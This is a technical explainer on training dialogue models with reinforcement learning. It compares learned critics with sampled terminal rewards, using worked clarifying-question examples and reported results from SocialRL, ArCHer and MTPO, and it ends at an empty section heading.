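# Critics and sampled returns in multi-turn dialogue training: bias, variance and failures of prediction

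## Dialogue training, returns and critics: the background

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes some text, a scoring procedure assigns the text a number, and an update to the model's weights makes high-scoring text more likely. When the text is a whole conversation, the score often comes only at the end. A support assistant may send ten replies before anyone knows whether the customer's problem is solved, and the training procedure must then divide the credit or blame among the replies.

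One way to divide the credit among replies is to use a critic, a second model that predicts from the conversation so far what score it will end up with. A reply gets credit if the predicted score is higher after it than before. Another way uses the scores that sampled conversations actually earned instead of predictions. Both approaches estimate the same quantity, but they make different kinds of errors.

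### Scoring a reply and scoring a conversation

Dialogue training usually starts from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and the standard recipe dates from OpenAI's InstructGPT. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) first fine-tuned GPT-3 on replies that contractors had written to about 13,000 prompts. Contractors then ranked the model's outputs for 33,000 prompts, and the team trained a reward model to predict which output they would prefer. Finally, the team used PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, to train the language model to score well with the reward model on 31,000 prompts without human labels. The contractors preferred the outputs of the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

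Turning rankings into scores requires an assumption, usually the Bradley–Terry model, under which the probability that a person prefers reply $y$ to reply $y'$ is $\sigma(r(y) - r(y'))$, where $r$ is the hidden reward and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, and a gap of 2 gives about 88% for the reply with the higher reward. Most recipes also penalise the dialogue model for moving far from its starting point, so that it does not learn to score well by exploiting errors in the reward model.

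In this form, RLHF optimizes only the immediate reward. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, lists the ways it differs from textbook reinforcement learning, and the important one here is that each episode ends after a single reply. The model answers a prompt from a dataset, the reward model scores the answer, and the answer has no influence on the next prompt. Statisticians call this a bandit problem.

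In a conversation, what the user writes is partly random and depends on what the assistant wrote earlier. Gao, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Regressing the Relative Future*, describe a common shortcut that ignores this by treating everything before the last reply in a logged conversation as one long prompt and training the model only on that reply. The model then learns to finish conversations that another model began. In use, its own earlier replies shape the history, which may be quite different from the logged ones. This mismatch is called covariate shift.

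Judging replies one by one is also a problem, because a reply's value can depend on what follows. Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, give the example of a chatbot that can either answer a query directly or ask the user for more details. Answering is usually right. If the chatbot lacks the information to answer well, asking may be better, but a rater who sees only the two candidate replies can hardly tell. The rater would have to see how the user responds to the question and how the chatbot uses that response. Similarly, a seller's high opening price looks bad alone but may be good as part of a strategy.

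### States, returns and values

A conversation has $M$ turns, each consisting of a user message and the assistant's complete reply to it. The dialogue state $s_m$ is the conversation up to and including the user message in turn $m$, and $a_m$ is the assistant's reply. The policy $\pi_\theta$ is the language model in training, with weights $\theta$, which assigns probability $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ to reply $a$ in state $s$. The user's next message is then drawn from a distribution that depends on $s_m$ and $a_m$. Appending the reply and the new message to $s_m$ gives $s_{m+1}$.

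This makes dialogue a Markov decision process, in which the next state depends only on the present state and action. The condition holds almost by definition, since the state is the entire history. The transcript may still leave out things that matter. In the social role-plays that *SocialRL* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses for training, the other party has a goal hidden from the policy, so the probabilities of the next message average over all the goals that fit the transcript.

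Training requires many conversations, but real users are rarely available during it, so a language model called a user simulator commonly plays the user. Gao and colleagues used Llama-3.1-70B-it, a model much larger than the 8-billion-parameter assistant they were training. Jiang, Samanta and colleagues (2025) warn in *Iterative Policy Optimization* that user simulators are hard to build and validate, and that none exist for many specialised tasks.

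Let $r_m$ be the reward that follows turn $m$. The return from turn $m$ is the sum of rewards from there to the end,

$$G_m = \sum_{k=m}^{M} \gamma^{\,k-m}\, r_k ,$$

where the discount $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less. Often there is only a terminal reward $R$, a single score for the whole conversation, so that $r_M = R$ and every earlier reward is zero. Without a discount ($\gamma = 1$, the setting from here on unless stated otherwise), the return is then the same number, $R$, at every turn.

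Three averages describe how good a position or a move is:

$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}[G_m \mid s_m = s], \qquad Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}[G_m \mid s_m = s,\, a_m = a], \qquad A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s).$$

The value $V$ is the average return from a state when the assistant follows the current policy. The action value $Q$ is the average return from that state when the assistant gives reply $a$ first and follows the policy afterwards. The advantage $A = Q - V$ is how much better reply $a$ does than the policy's replies do on average in that state. All three depend on the policy and on the population of users.

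### An example with a clarifying question

An invented example, modelled on the chatbot of Shani and colleagues, illustrates these quantities. A user sends a vague request. The assistant either asks a clarifying question or answers at once, each with probability 0.5. Asking leads to an "informed" state, in which the transcript contains the detail the assistant needs, with probability 0.7. Answering at once leads there with probability 0.3, because some users volunteer the detail when they correct a poor answer. Otherwise the state is "uninformed". The assistant then replies a second time, and the conversation ends. It succeeds with probability 0.8 from the informed state and 0.2 from the uninformed state. The reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure.

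| First reply | Next state | Probability of this path | Chance of success from there |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asks | Informed | 0.35 | 0.8 |
| Asks | Uninformed | 0.15 | 0.2 |
| Answers | Informed | 0.15 | 0.8 |
| Answers | Uninformed | 0.35 | 0.2 |

The values of the informed and uninformed states are 0.8 and 0.2. Working backwards from them gives the action values of the two opening replies, and then the value of the opening state:

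$$Q(\text{ask}) = 0.7 \times 0.8 + 0.3 \times 0.2 = 0.62$$
$$Q(\text{answer}) = 0.3 \times 0.8 + 0.7 \times 0.2 = 0.38$$
$$V(\text{start}) = 0.5 \times 0.62 + 0.5 \times 0.38 = 0.5$$

So asking has an advantage of +0.12 and answering has an advantage of −0.12. These values can't be read from a single conversation, because each one ends in 0 or 1, and 38% of those that open with asking, the better reply, still fail.

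### The policy gradient and its baseline

Training aims to raise the average terminal reward, $J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}[R]$, by moving the weights along its gradient. The probability of a whole conversation is a product: the probability of the opening message, times the policy's probability for each reply, times the user's probability for each later message. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and only the policy's terms contain $\theta$. The user's terms therefore vanish on differentiation, and nobody needs a formula for how users behave. What remains is the policy gradient for $M$ turns:

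$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{m=1}^{M} U_m\, G_m\right], \qquad U_m = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_m \mid s_m).$$

The vector $U_m$ points in the direction that makes reply $a_m$ more probable. The REINFORCE algorithm samples conversations, pushes up each reply's probability in proportion to the return that followed, and averages these updates. If there are intermediate rewards, the weight on $U_m$ excludes those from before turn $m$, since the reply could not have affected them.

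With a single terminal reward, this formula gives the same gradient whether a text is treated as many small actions or one big action, because the same $R$ multiplies every term. Jang (2026) explains this in *AlphaGo Podcast Errata*, correcting his earlier suggestion that many small actions give a noisier gradient. His argument concerns tokens, the word fragments that a model writes one at a time, but the same algebra applies to turns. Dividing a conversation into turns changes the gradient only if the formula includes a quantity that differs from turn to turn.

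A baseline is such a quantity. It is a number $b(s_m)$ that the training procedure subtracts from the return, so that the weight on a reply becomes $G_m - b(s_m)$. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a tutorial, gives the intuition: the raw return measures how good the outcome was, and the difference measures how good it was compared with what one could expect from that state. The subtraction leaves the average gradient unchanged as long as the baseline depends on the state alone. Given $s_m$,

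$$
\begin{aligned}
\mathbb{E}[U_m\, b(s_m) \mid s_m] &= b(s_m) \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s_m)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s_m) \\
&= b(s_m) \sum_a \nabla_\theta\, \pi_\theta(a \mid s_m) \\
&= b(s_m)\, \nabla_\theta 1 = 0 .
\end{aligned}
$$

The second line uses $\pi \nabla \log \pi = \nabla \pi$, and the third uses the fact that probabilities sum to 1. The proof holds even if the baseline is a poor prediction.

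The clarifying question example shows this in numbers. Let one weight $\theta$ control the first reply, with the probability of asking equal to $\sigma(\theta)$, and hold the second reply's behaviour fixed. At $\theta = 0$, $U_1$ is +0.5 if the assistant asks and −0.5 if it answers. Without a baseline, the average gradient is $0.5 \times 0.5 \times 0.62 - 0.5 \times 0.5 \times 0.38 = 0.06$. A baseline of 0.5 gives the same average, and so does an absurdly high baseline of 10, although individual samples are then roughly −5 or +5.

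The baseline can depend on more than the state. Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, allow it to be random and to depend on other sampled replies to the same prompt, provided that it is independent of the reply it helps to score. If it depends on that reply, the proof fails, and *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) notes that the resulting error can lead training towards a worse policy.

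Since $Q$ is the average of $G_m$ given the state and the reply, the gradient also equals $\mathbb{E}[\sum_m U_m A^\pi(s_m, a_m)]$. The practical problem is therefore to estimate advantages.

### Bias and variance

An estimator is a rule for guessing a fixed quantity from random samples. Its bias is its average guess, over many repetitions, minus the true quantity. Its variance is the average squared distance of the guesses from their own average. For a gradient, which has one entry per weight, the variance is usually measured as the sum of the entries' variances. The expected squared error is the squared bias plus the variance, so either can make an estimator inaccurate.

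The opening state in the example has a value of 0.5. A single sampled conversation returns 0 or 1 with equal probability, so its result is an unbiased estimate of that value with a variance of 0.25. Averaging 25 independent conversations reduces the variance to 0.01. A predictor that always outputs 0.6 has zero variance and a bias of 0.1, so its expected squared error is also 0.01. Averaging 100 conversations would reduce the expected squared error to 0.0025, while querying the fixed predictor 100 times would leave its error unchanged.

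### Critics, sampled returns and two algorithms

A critic, written $V_\phi$, is a learned model with its own weights $\phi$ that predicts the value of a state; some critics take a state and a reply and predict $Q$. With language models, the critic is typically another copy of the model that outputs a number instead of a word. Wang and colleagues train theirs by minimising the squared difference between its prediction at each turn and the return that followed. A common measure of how well a critic predicts returns is explained variance, the share of the variation in returns that its predictions account for.

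The Monte Carlo return is the observed return of a sampled conversation, used as an estimate of value. Computing it requires a finished conversation but no model. It can serve as the weight in the policy gradient, as above, or as the training target for a critic, which is how Jiang and colleagues use it. In the example, subtracting the baseline 0.5 from the Monte Carlo return leaves +0.5 after a success and −0.5 after a failure. Over many conversations that open with a question, these differences average 0.12, the advantage of asking.

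The temporal-difference error compares two successive predictions:

$$\delta_m = r_m + \gamma V_\phi(s_{m+1}) - V_\phi(s_m),$$

with the value set to zero once the conversation has ended. The critic's prediction at $s_{m+1}$ stands in for the unseen rest of the conversation, a substitution that goes by the name of bootstrapping. If the critic in the example were exact, a question that led to the informed state would have an error of $0.8 - 0.5 = +0.3$, and a question that led to the uninformed state $0.2 - 0.5 = -0.3$. The average over users is $0.7 \times 0.3 - 0.3 \times 0.3 = 0.12$, again the advantage of asking. With an inexact critic the average need not come out right. Generalized advantage estimation (GAE) mixes temporal-difference errors with Monte Carlo returns.

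Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a policy-gradient method with limited update steps. Sampling is expensive, so PPO takes several gradient steps on one batch; Lambert gives one to four as common practice. After the first step the policy is no longer the one that produced the batch. PPO corrects for this with the ratio $\rho$ of a reply's new probability to its old one, and it maximises the average of

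$$\min\big(\rho\,\hat{A},\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}\big),$$

where $\hat{A}$ is the estimated advantage and $\epsilon$ is a small number, 0.2 in the work of Wang and colleagues. The clip function holds the ratio between 0.8 and 1.2. Once a reply with a positive advantage has become more than 20% likelier, its gradient is zero and the batch pushes it no further; the same goes for a reply with a negative advantage that has become more than 20% less likely. Many implementations compute the ratio for each token, whereas Wang and colleagues define it for the whole reply. PPO normally gets $\hat{A}$ from a critic through GAE. The guarantee proved above for baselines does not extend to the clipped objective, nor to an inexact critic that bootstraps.

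Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) keeps PPO's clipped ratio and replaces the critic. For each prompt the policy produces a group of $G$ samples, and sample $i$ receives the advantage

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \bar{R}}{\sigma_R},$$

where $\bar{R}$ and $\sigma_R$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. In its simplest form for dialogue, a sample is a whole conversation from the same opening message, and all its replies share one advantage. If three conversations out of four succeed, every reply in the successful ones gets about +0.58 and every reply in the failed one about −1.73, whether or not the assistant asked its question. The group mean breaks the independence condition slightly, because it includes the reward of the sample it helps to score. Han and Hu show that, without the division by $\sigma_R$, the damage is only a shrinkage of the gradient by the factor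 $(G-1)/G$, which a larger learning rate undoes. Leaving each sample out of its own baseline removes the shrinkage altogether. The division by $\sigma_R$ rescales the gradient as well, and Wang and colleagues calculate that what remains after allowing for the scale is an error that fades in proportion to $1/G$.

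## The case for a learned critic

Conversations that open with the same message soon diverge. By the fifth turn, one customer may have confirmed that the fix works while another is threatening to cancel. If both conversations end in success, the fifth reply to the first customer deserves little credit, because success was already likely, while the reply to the second probably helped, because success was unlikely at that point. GRPO gives both replies the same credit because its group average is the same at every turn.

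This adds noise to the gradient without biasing it. A critic that predicts a separate value for each state removes this noise, because the transcript shows which customer is which.

### How much noise a shared average leaves

The clarifying question example puts a number on this. Half of its conversations reach the second turn in the informed state, where the chance of success is 0.8, and half in the uninformed state, where it is 0.2. The weight on the second reply is the reward minus a baseline. With the constant 0.5 as the baseline, the weight is always +0.5 or −0.5, so the mean squared advantage is 0.25. With the true state value as the baseline, a success from the informed state has a weight of +0.2 and a failure has a weight of −0.8, which gives a mean square of

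$$0.8 \times 0.2^2 + 0.2 \times 0.8^2 = 0.032 + 0.128 = 0.16 .$$

The uninformed state also gives 0.16, by symmetry. This is 0.09 less than 0.25, and 0.09 is the square of 0.3, the distance between the constant baseline and the value of either state. By the law of total variance, the variance of the reward (0.25) is the average variance within a state (0.16) plus the variance of the state values (0.09). A perfect critic removes only the variance of the state values.

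An imperfect critic adds the mean square of its errors to the 0.16, so it helps only if its root-mean-square error is below 0.3. A critic that predicts 0.6 and 0.4 for the two states is wrong by 0.2 each time but still lowers the total from 0.25 to 0.20. A critic that is exact in the informed state but predicts 0.9 in the uninformed one raises the total to about 0.40, which is worse than using no critic.

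A critic cannot improve on the constant at the first turn, because every conversation in the example starts from the same state. With a terminal reward, the value of each state is the average of the values of the states that can follow it, so the spread of values can grow from turn to turn but cannot shrink. A critic therefore helps mostly in the later turns. In the example, the mean squares for the two turns add up to 0.50 with the constant and 0.41 with exact values, a reduction of 18%.

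### The decomposition in SocialRL

Wang and colleagues carry out the same calculation for a conversation of $M$ turns, as their reason for training with PPO and not with GRPO. They compare two idealised gradient estimators that differ only in the baseline:

$$g_{\text{PPO}} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} U_m\big(G_m - V^\pi(s_m)\big), \qquad g_{\text{GRPO}} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} U_m\big(G_m - b_m\big).$$

PPO has an exact critic here, and $b_m$ is a number that GRPO computes from a large group of conversations without regard to the state. The two estimators have the same average. To compare their noise, split GRPO's weight in two:

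$$G_m - b_m = \big(G_m - V^\pi(s_m)\big) + \big(V^\pi(s_m) - b_m\big).$$

The first bracket is the part of the return that nobody could have predicted from the state. The second is the mismatch between the state's value and the baseline. The noise from turn $m$ depends on the average of $\|U_m\|^2$ times the squared weight, and squaring the weight produces the square of each bracket plus twice their product. Within a given state the mismatch is a fixed number and the first bracket averages zero, so the product drops out as long as the size of $U_m$ has nothing to do with the return. Wang and colleagues assume this. They also assume that the noise from different turns is uncorrelated, which lets them add up the variances of the turns. The result is

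$$\operatorname{Var}_{\text{GRPO}} \approx \operatorname{Var}_{\text{PPO}} + \Delta, \qquad \Delta = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \mathbb{E}\Big[\|U_m\|^2 \big(V^\pi(s_m) - b_m\big)^2\Big].$$

$\Delta$ is a sum of squares, so it can't be negative, and it is zero only if GRPO's baseline equals the value of every state that the policy reaches. At the second turn of the example, PPO's variance is 0.16 and GRPO's is higher by $\Delta = 0.09$, both in units of $\|U_2\|^2$, so GRPO would need roughly 56% more conversations than PPO to estimate that turn's gradient equally well.

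Real critics make errors. If the critic predicts $V^\pi(s) + \epsilon(s)$, its errors add a term of the same form to PPO's variance:

$$\Delta_\epsilon = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \mathbb{E}\Big[\|U_m\|^2\, \epsilon(s_m)^2\Big].$$

The critic has the advantage only while $\Delta_\epsilon < \Delta$, a condition that generalizes the 0.3 threshold. The case for a critic therefore depends on its prediction error, which one can measure.

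The critic's advantage does not necessarily grow with the length of the conversation. According to Wang and colleagues, $\Delta$ grows at least in proportion to the number of turns if the average mismatch per turn does not shrink toward zero, but PPO's own variance grows too, so the ratio of the two variances may rise, fall or stay the same.

### Weak points in the derivation

The assumption about the size of $U_m$ fails when some replies are much rarer than others. Suppose training has already raised the probability of asking the clarifying question to 0.9. The value of the opening state is then $0.9 \times 0.62 + 0.1 \times 0.38 = 0.596$. In the one-weight version of the example, $U_1$ is +0.1 when the assistant asks and −0.9 when it answers at once, so almost all the noise comes from the rare conversations in which it answers at once. The baseline that minimises the noise is therefore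 0.404, which is close to the success rate of those conversations, 0.38, and far from the true value. The average of $U_1^2$ times the squared weight is 0.0250 with the true value as the baseline and 0.0225 with a constant of 0.5, so a perfect critic is about a tenth noisier here than an arbitrary constant. Wang and colleagues give the formula for the best baseline, which weights each return by $\|U_m\|^2$, and describe the true value as an approximation to it.

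With a terminal reward, the assumption of uncorrelated turns is probably fair in a long conversation where no single reply matters much, but not where one reply decides everything. One lucky success does push up every reply in the conversation together, but $U_m$ averages zero in every state, so the contributions of two turns are correlated only to the extent that the later reply affects the outcome.

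The example assumes a large group, which favours GRPO, but SocialRL samples four conversations per scenario. With a success-or-failure reward of variance 0.25, the average of the other three conversations in a group has a variance of about 0.08, nearly as large as the mismatch in the example. A critic avoids most of this noise because it learns from all scenarios.

The derivation treats PPO as if it subtracted an exact value from the full return. SocialRL's PPO, however, clips its updates and sets $\lambda$, the parameter that mixes bootstrapped and Monte Carlo estimates, to 0.95. With an inexact critic, any $\lambda$ below 1 can bias the gradient, so an error $\epsilon$ that only adds variance in the formula may also add bias in practice. Wang and colleagues say they do not analyse this bias.

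They also state a version of the condition for GRPO with its division by the standard deviation. This version is misleading because rescaling the gradient counts as a change in noise. Only the comparison on a common scale is relevant to which method learns better.

A larger problem is the baseline that Wang and colleagues attribute to GRPO. Their multi-turn version takes the mean of the rewards over all turns of all conversations in the group, subtracts this mean from the reward at every turn, and then sums the results from the present turn to the end. With rewards at every turn this seems natural. With a terminal reward only, it goes wrong. Take five turns, no discount and a mean terminal reward of 0.5. The mean reward per turn is 0.1, and the effective baseline is 0.1 times the number of turns left:

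| Turn | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average return from this turn | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Pooled GRPO baseline | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Squared shortfall | 0 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.16 |

At the last turn the baseline is 0.1, although the average return is still 0.5. This gap adds 0.16 to the mismatch at that turn, more than the 0.09 that came from real differences between states in the two-turn example. The plain group average of whole-conversation rewards, which is 0.5 at every turn, would remove the gap without a critic, and so would a separate average for each turn number. So part of $\Delta$ comes from this form of GRPO, and only the spread of values among states at the same turn is a reason to use a critic.

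SocialRL's own rewards reduce the problem but don't remove it, because they combine a score for each reply with an outcome reward given at the last turn. If the reply scores have the same average at every turn, the pooled baseline at the last turn of a ten-turn conversation is too low by nine tenths of the average outcome reward.

### SocialRL's comparison of PPO and GRPO

SocialRL's role-plays come mainly from SOTOPIA-π, which has 1,773 synthetic scenarios, 259 of them used for testing. The policy plays a character with a private goal, such as getting a friend to play faster in a board game without offending him. The conversations typically last 10 to 20 turns.

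After each reply, a reward model with 35 billion parameters writes two to four pass-or-fail criteria for each of six qualities. Two of the qualities concern progress towards the goal, two concern the relationship and the character's persona, and two concern coherence and conversational quality. The model checks the reply against these criteria and weights the qualities, giving more weight to rapport early in the conversation and to the goal in the middle. The weighted score, multiplied by 0.3, is the reward for that turn. The last turn also receives the outcome reward. Every token of a reply gets the same advantage.

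For the controlled comparison, Wang and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen2.5-7B with PPO and another with their multi-turn GRPO, using the same rewards, and tested each in dialogues with GPT-5.5 in the other role. A judge model counted a goal as achieved only if it could cite a line in the dialogue that confirmed it, and rated the change in the relationship from −1 to 1. A separate run used PPO without the rewards for individual replies.

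| Training of Qwen2.5-7B | Goal achievement | Relationship change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 52.5% | 0.458 |
| GRPO, all rewards | 53.4% | 0.436 |
| PPO, outcome reward only | 53.2% | 0.460 |
| PPO, all rewards | 63.3% | 0.516 |

PPO finishes 9.9 points ahead of GRPO in goal achievement. Wang and colleagues take this as support for their variance argument, and the difference is in the direction the argument predicts. It is odd, though, that GRPO hardly improved on the untrained model and slightly worsened the relationship score, because extra variance should make it learn more slowly. A very large mismatch, the pooled baseline or unsuitable settings could explain this. The implementation notes give learning rates, $\lambda$ and a clipping range for PPO but nothing specific to GRPO. The paper reports neither the variance of the gradients nor the critic's error, so readers cannot check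 whether $\Delta$ was large in these runs.

The comparison used one backbone and one opponent, so it shows that PPO with a critic can beat this form of GRPO by a wide margin, but not how wide the margin usually is. SocialRL's other results suggest that the margin varies a great deal. Against the same opponent, PPO with all rewards raised Gemma-3-4B from 37.6% to 60.3%, but it raised Qwen3-8B only from 60.9% to 62.2%. PPO could lead GRPO by 9.9 points with Qwen3-8B only if GRPO training made that model more than eight points worse. The standard deviation for the trained Qwen2.5-7B, about half a point, comes from five repeats of the evaluation, so it does not include the variation between training runs, which can be considerable in reinforcement learning.

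The run without rewards for individual replies is the most informative one for anyone who has only a terminal reward. It kept the critic but gained only 0.7 points over no training. The improvement depended on a judge that scored every reply, even though a critic should in theory turn a late reward into credit for each earlier turn. The experiment has no matching GRPO run on the outcome reward alone, so it doesn't show how the two methods compare where a critic should matter most.

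### ArCHer: learning from the critic's predictions

SocialRL uses its critic mainly to reduce the noise in returns from real conversations. A critic can also replace the return, which allows old conversations to be reused for training. PPO discards its data after a few updates, which is wasteful when each conversation requires a person or a slow simulator.

Zhou, Zanette and colleagues (2024), in *ArCHer*, designed a method around this second use. It runs one learning algorithm over whole replies and another over the tokens inside a reply. The upper level has two models, one that predicts the action value $Q(s,a)$ of a reply and one that predicts the value $V(s)$ of a state. Each round of training goes as follows:

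1. The current policy holds some conversations. Their turns go into a store that also contains the turns from all earlier rounds.
2. The action-value model trains on stored turns. Its target for reply $a_m$ in state $s_m$ is $r_m + \gamma \bar V(s_{m+1})$, where $\bar V$ is a slowly updated copy of the state-value model.
3. The state-value model trains on stored states. The current policy writes new replies to each of them, and the target is the average of the action-value model's predictions for those replies.
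4. The policy trains on its own new replies to stored states. Every token in a reply gets the same weight, the predicted advantage $Q(s,a) - V(s)$.

The third step makes old conversations usable. The states come from earlier policies, but the current policy writes the replies, and no user has to answer them. Within a single turn, the fourth step is almost the same as standard RLHF with the critic in place of the reward model. To limit overestimation, Zhou and colleagues train two copies of each model and use the lower prediction. They also prove that the worst-case bound on the advantage error is smaller for a critic over replies than for a critic over tokens, by a factor that grows with the square root of the maximum reply length.

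In the clarifying question example, exact models would always give the opening question a weight of $0.62 - 0.5 = +0.12$ and an immediate answer a weight of −0.12. The mean square of these weights is 0.0144, compared with 0.25 for the reward minus its baseline, because neither the user's response nor the final outcome adds noise. No baseline alone can reduce it nearly this much, but the critic's errors can now bias the gradient. If the action-value model overrated immediate answers by 0.3, it would estimate their value at 0.68, above the 0.62 for asking. Every update would then favour the worse reply, and averaging over more replies would not correct this.

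Zhou and colleagues tested ArCHer on text games and a simulated web shop, mostly with GPT-2, a model of about 100 million parameters. In one game, Twenty Questions, the model must guess a hidden word from a list of 157 by asking yes-or-no questions, and it loses a point for each step until it succeeds. PPO with a token-level critic needed more than 100,000 conversations to reach an average return just above −17. ArCHer needed fewer than 1,000, which is the basis for the claim that it is 100 times more sample-efficient. It also beat the other methods on the three other harder tasks and matched the best of them on a simple detective game.

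Both methods in this comparison have a critic. ArCHer differs from token-level PPO in reusing old data and assigning values to whole replies, so the factor of 100 does not measure the benefit of having a critic. Filtered behavioural cloning is a better comparison because it needs no critic. It trains the model to imitate the tenth of recent conversations with the highest total reward. It improved quickly and then stopped, while ArCHer improved slowly at first, while its critic was still inaccurate, but ended higher. Training also became unstable when the store held only the latest 48 conversations. All the tasks had rewards that a program could compute, and Zhou and colleagues note that thousands of conversations are still too many for training with live people, where perhaps 100 would be available.

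The results have not carried over well to newer models and social dialogue. Wang and colleagues reimplemented ArCHer on Qwen2.5-7B with the SOTOPIA-π data and tested it on four benchmarks, including AgentSense, which uses scenes from film and television scripts, often with more than two characters. The table shows goal achievement, averaged over four opponent models. The Sotopia-RL method in the table trains each reply separately with GRPO and has no critic.

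| Benchmark | Untrained | ArCHer | Sotopia-RL | SocialRL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SOTOPIA-π (%) | 42.3 | 41.6 | 48.6 | 52.3 |
| AgentSense (%) | 58.4 | 55.9 | 64.1 | 66.7 |
| SOTOPIA-All (0–10) | 5.78 | 5.78 | 6.53 | 6.95 |
| SOTOPIA-Hard (0–10) | 4.55 | 4.71 | 5.09 | 5.99 |

On AgentSense, ArCHer scored 55.9%, below the untrained model's 58.4%, and training with ArCHer made almost no difference on the other benchmarks. Some caution is warranted because researchers who propose a rival method have less reason to tune a baseline than its inventors would, and none of these models trained on AgentSense scenes. Still, Sotopia-RL did better on all four benchmarks without a critic. ArCHer plausibly did worse because it depends heavily on its critic's accuracy, and social outcomes are harder to predict than progress in a guessing game. This is a guess, since the published numbers do not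 include the error of ArCHer's critic.

### A critic for comparisons between conversations

The critic described so far predicts a numerical reward, but often the only feedback is a judgement that one conversation was better than another. The usual approach is to fit a Bradley–Terry reward model, which gives each conversation a score, to these judgements. However, no set of scores can represent a judge who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Shani and colleagues instead define values directly in terms of preferences.

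Let $\mathcal{P}(x \succ \pi')$ be the probability that a judge prefers the finished conversation $x$ to one that policy $\pi'$ produces from the same starting point, for example the same topic for a lesson. The preference-based action value is

$$Q^{\pi,\pi'}_\alpha(s_m,a_m) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\mathcal{P}(x \succ \pi') - \alpha \sum_{k=m}^{M} \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \mu)[s_k] \;\Big|\; s_m, a_m\Big],$$

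where $\pi$ completes the conversation after reply $a_m$. The second term is a penalty, with strength $\alpha$, for moving away from a fixed reference policy $\mu$; KL measures the difference between the two policies' probabilities for the next reply. Apart from this penalty, the value is the chance of winning. The critic looks at an unfinished conversation and predicts how likely it is to end up better than a rival conversation.

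The rival conversation has to start from the beginning rather than from the state being evaluated. If both conversations started from that state and followed the same policy, each would win half the time. Every state would then have a value of 0.5, and the critic could not learn which states are worth reaching.

In the clarifying question example, suppose that the judge always prefers a success to a failure and breaks ties with a coin toss. The rival succeeds half the time, so a success wins with probability 0.75 and a failure with probability 0.25. Without the penalty, the value of the informed state is $0.8 \times 0.75 + 0.2 \times 0.25 = 0.65$, and that of the uninformed state is 0.35. Asking has a value of 0.56 and answering 0.44. The advantages are +0.06 and −0.06, half as large as with numerical rewards and with the same signs.

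The training algorithm, multi-turn preference optimization (MTPO), uses self-play. From each starting point, the current policy generates two complete conversations, and a preference model that Shani and colleagues train beforehand gives the probability that one beats the other. GAE then uses a critic's value estimate for each turn to convert this probability into an advantage for each reply. When the values of all states are exact, the algorithm provably approaches a Nash equilibrium, here a policy that no other policy can beat more than half the time once the penalty is included. The distance to the equilibrium shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of iterations. The version for language models lacks this guarantee because it relies on a learned critic and omits a term that keeps successive policies close together.

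Shani and colleagues tested MTPO in Education Dialogue, where one model teaches a topic to another. The student has a preferred way of learning, such as discussion or hands-on work, which the teacher does not know in advance. Both are T5 models fine-tuned on conversations from Google's Gemini Ultra, and the preferences came from Gemini's judgements of what makes a good lesson. One single-turn baseline learned from a judge's comparisons of two candidate replies, based on their estimated effect on the rest of the lesson. Another learned from comparisons of complete lessons that continued from each candidate.

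Gemini Ultra then judged 1,000 lessons for each pair of methods. The entries are the average preference for MTPO, in a variant whose rival is a blend of the current and reference policies:

| Opponent of MTPO | Models with 770 million parameters | Models with 3 billion parameters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 91.4% | 95.9% |
| Single-turn RLHF | 72.3% | 95.1% |
| Multi-turn RLHF with a reward model | 71.2% | 86.1% |

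Multi-turn RLHF, which uses the same training procedure but replaces the preference probability with a learned reward, also beat single-turn RLHF, with 54.8% for the smaller models and 82% for the larger ones. With a smaller judge and three training seeds, it won 59% of comparisons against the competing method that had learned from completed lessons. Shani and colleagues suggest that estimates learned this way go out of date as the policy changes. If so, that is a reason to keep training a critic alongside the policy, but it is equally a reason to use fresh samples from the current policy.

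The results are strong evidence for judging whole conversations but weaker evidence for using a critic, because none of the main comparisons removes the critic while keeping the whole-conversation judgements. Giving every reply in the winning conversation the same credit might have worked nearly as well, or much worse. The experiments also used language models as students and judges, and the largest teacher had 3 billion parameters.

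A further experiment showed that a critic can learn about as much from comparisons as from numerical rewards. In a simulated car dealership, where the reward is the sale price, ordinary reinforcement learning on the price reached an average of 58.4 over five seeds. MTPO reached 57.1 with only comparisons from an online judge, and 58.6 with a preference model trained in advance. RLHF with a reward model trained on the same kind of comparisons reached 53.2.

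## The case for sampled terminal rewards without a critic

Once a conversation has ended, the training procedure has the actual reward and doesn't need to predict it. That reward is an unbiased sample of the value of every state the conversation passed through. Averaging over more conversations reduces the noise in these samples, but it doesn't remove a critic's systematic errors. If a critic overrates apologies, it does so in every conversation, and more conversations help only if the critic learns from them.

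A critic's prediction errors can bias the gradient when the algorithm bootstraps, and any critic uses memory and computing time. Training without a critic avoids both problems but increases variance, so the case for it is stronger when that variance is small.

### The argument from single replies

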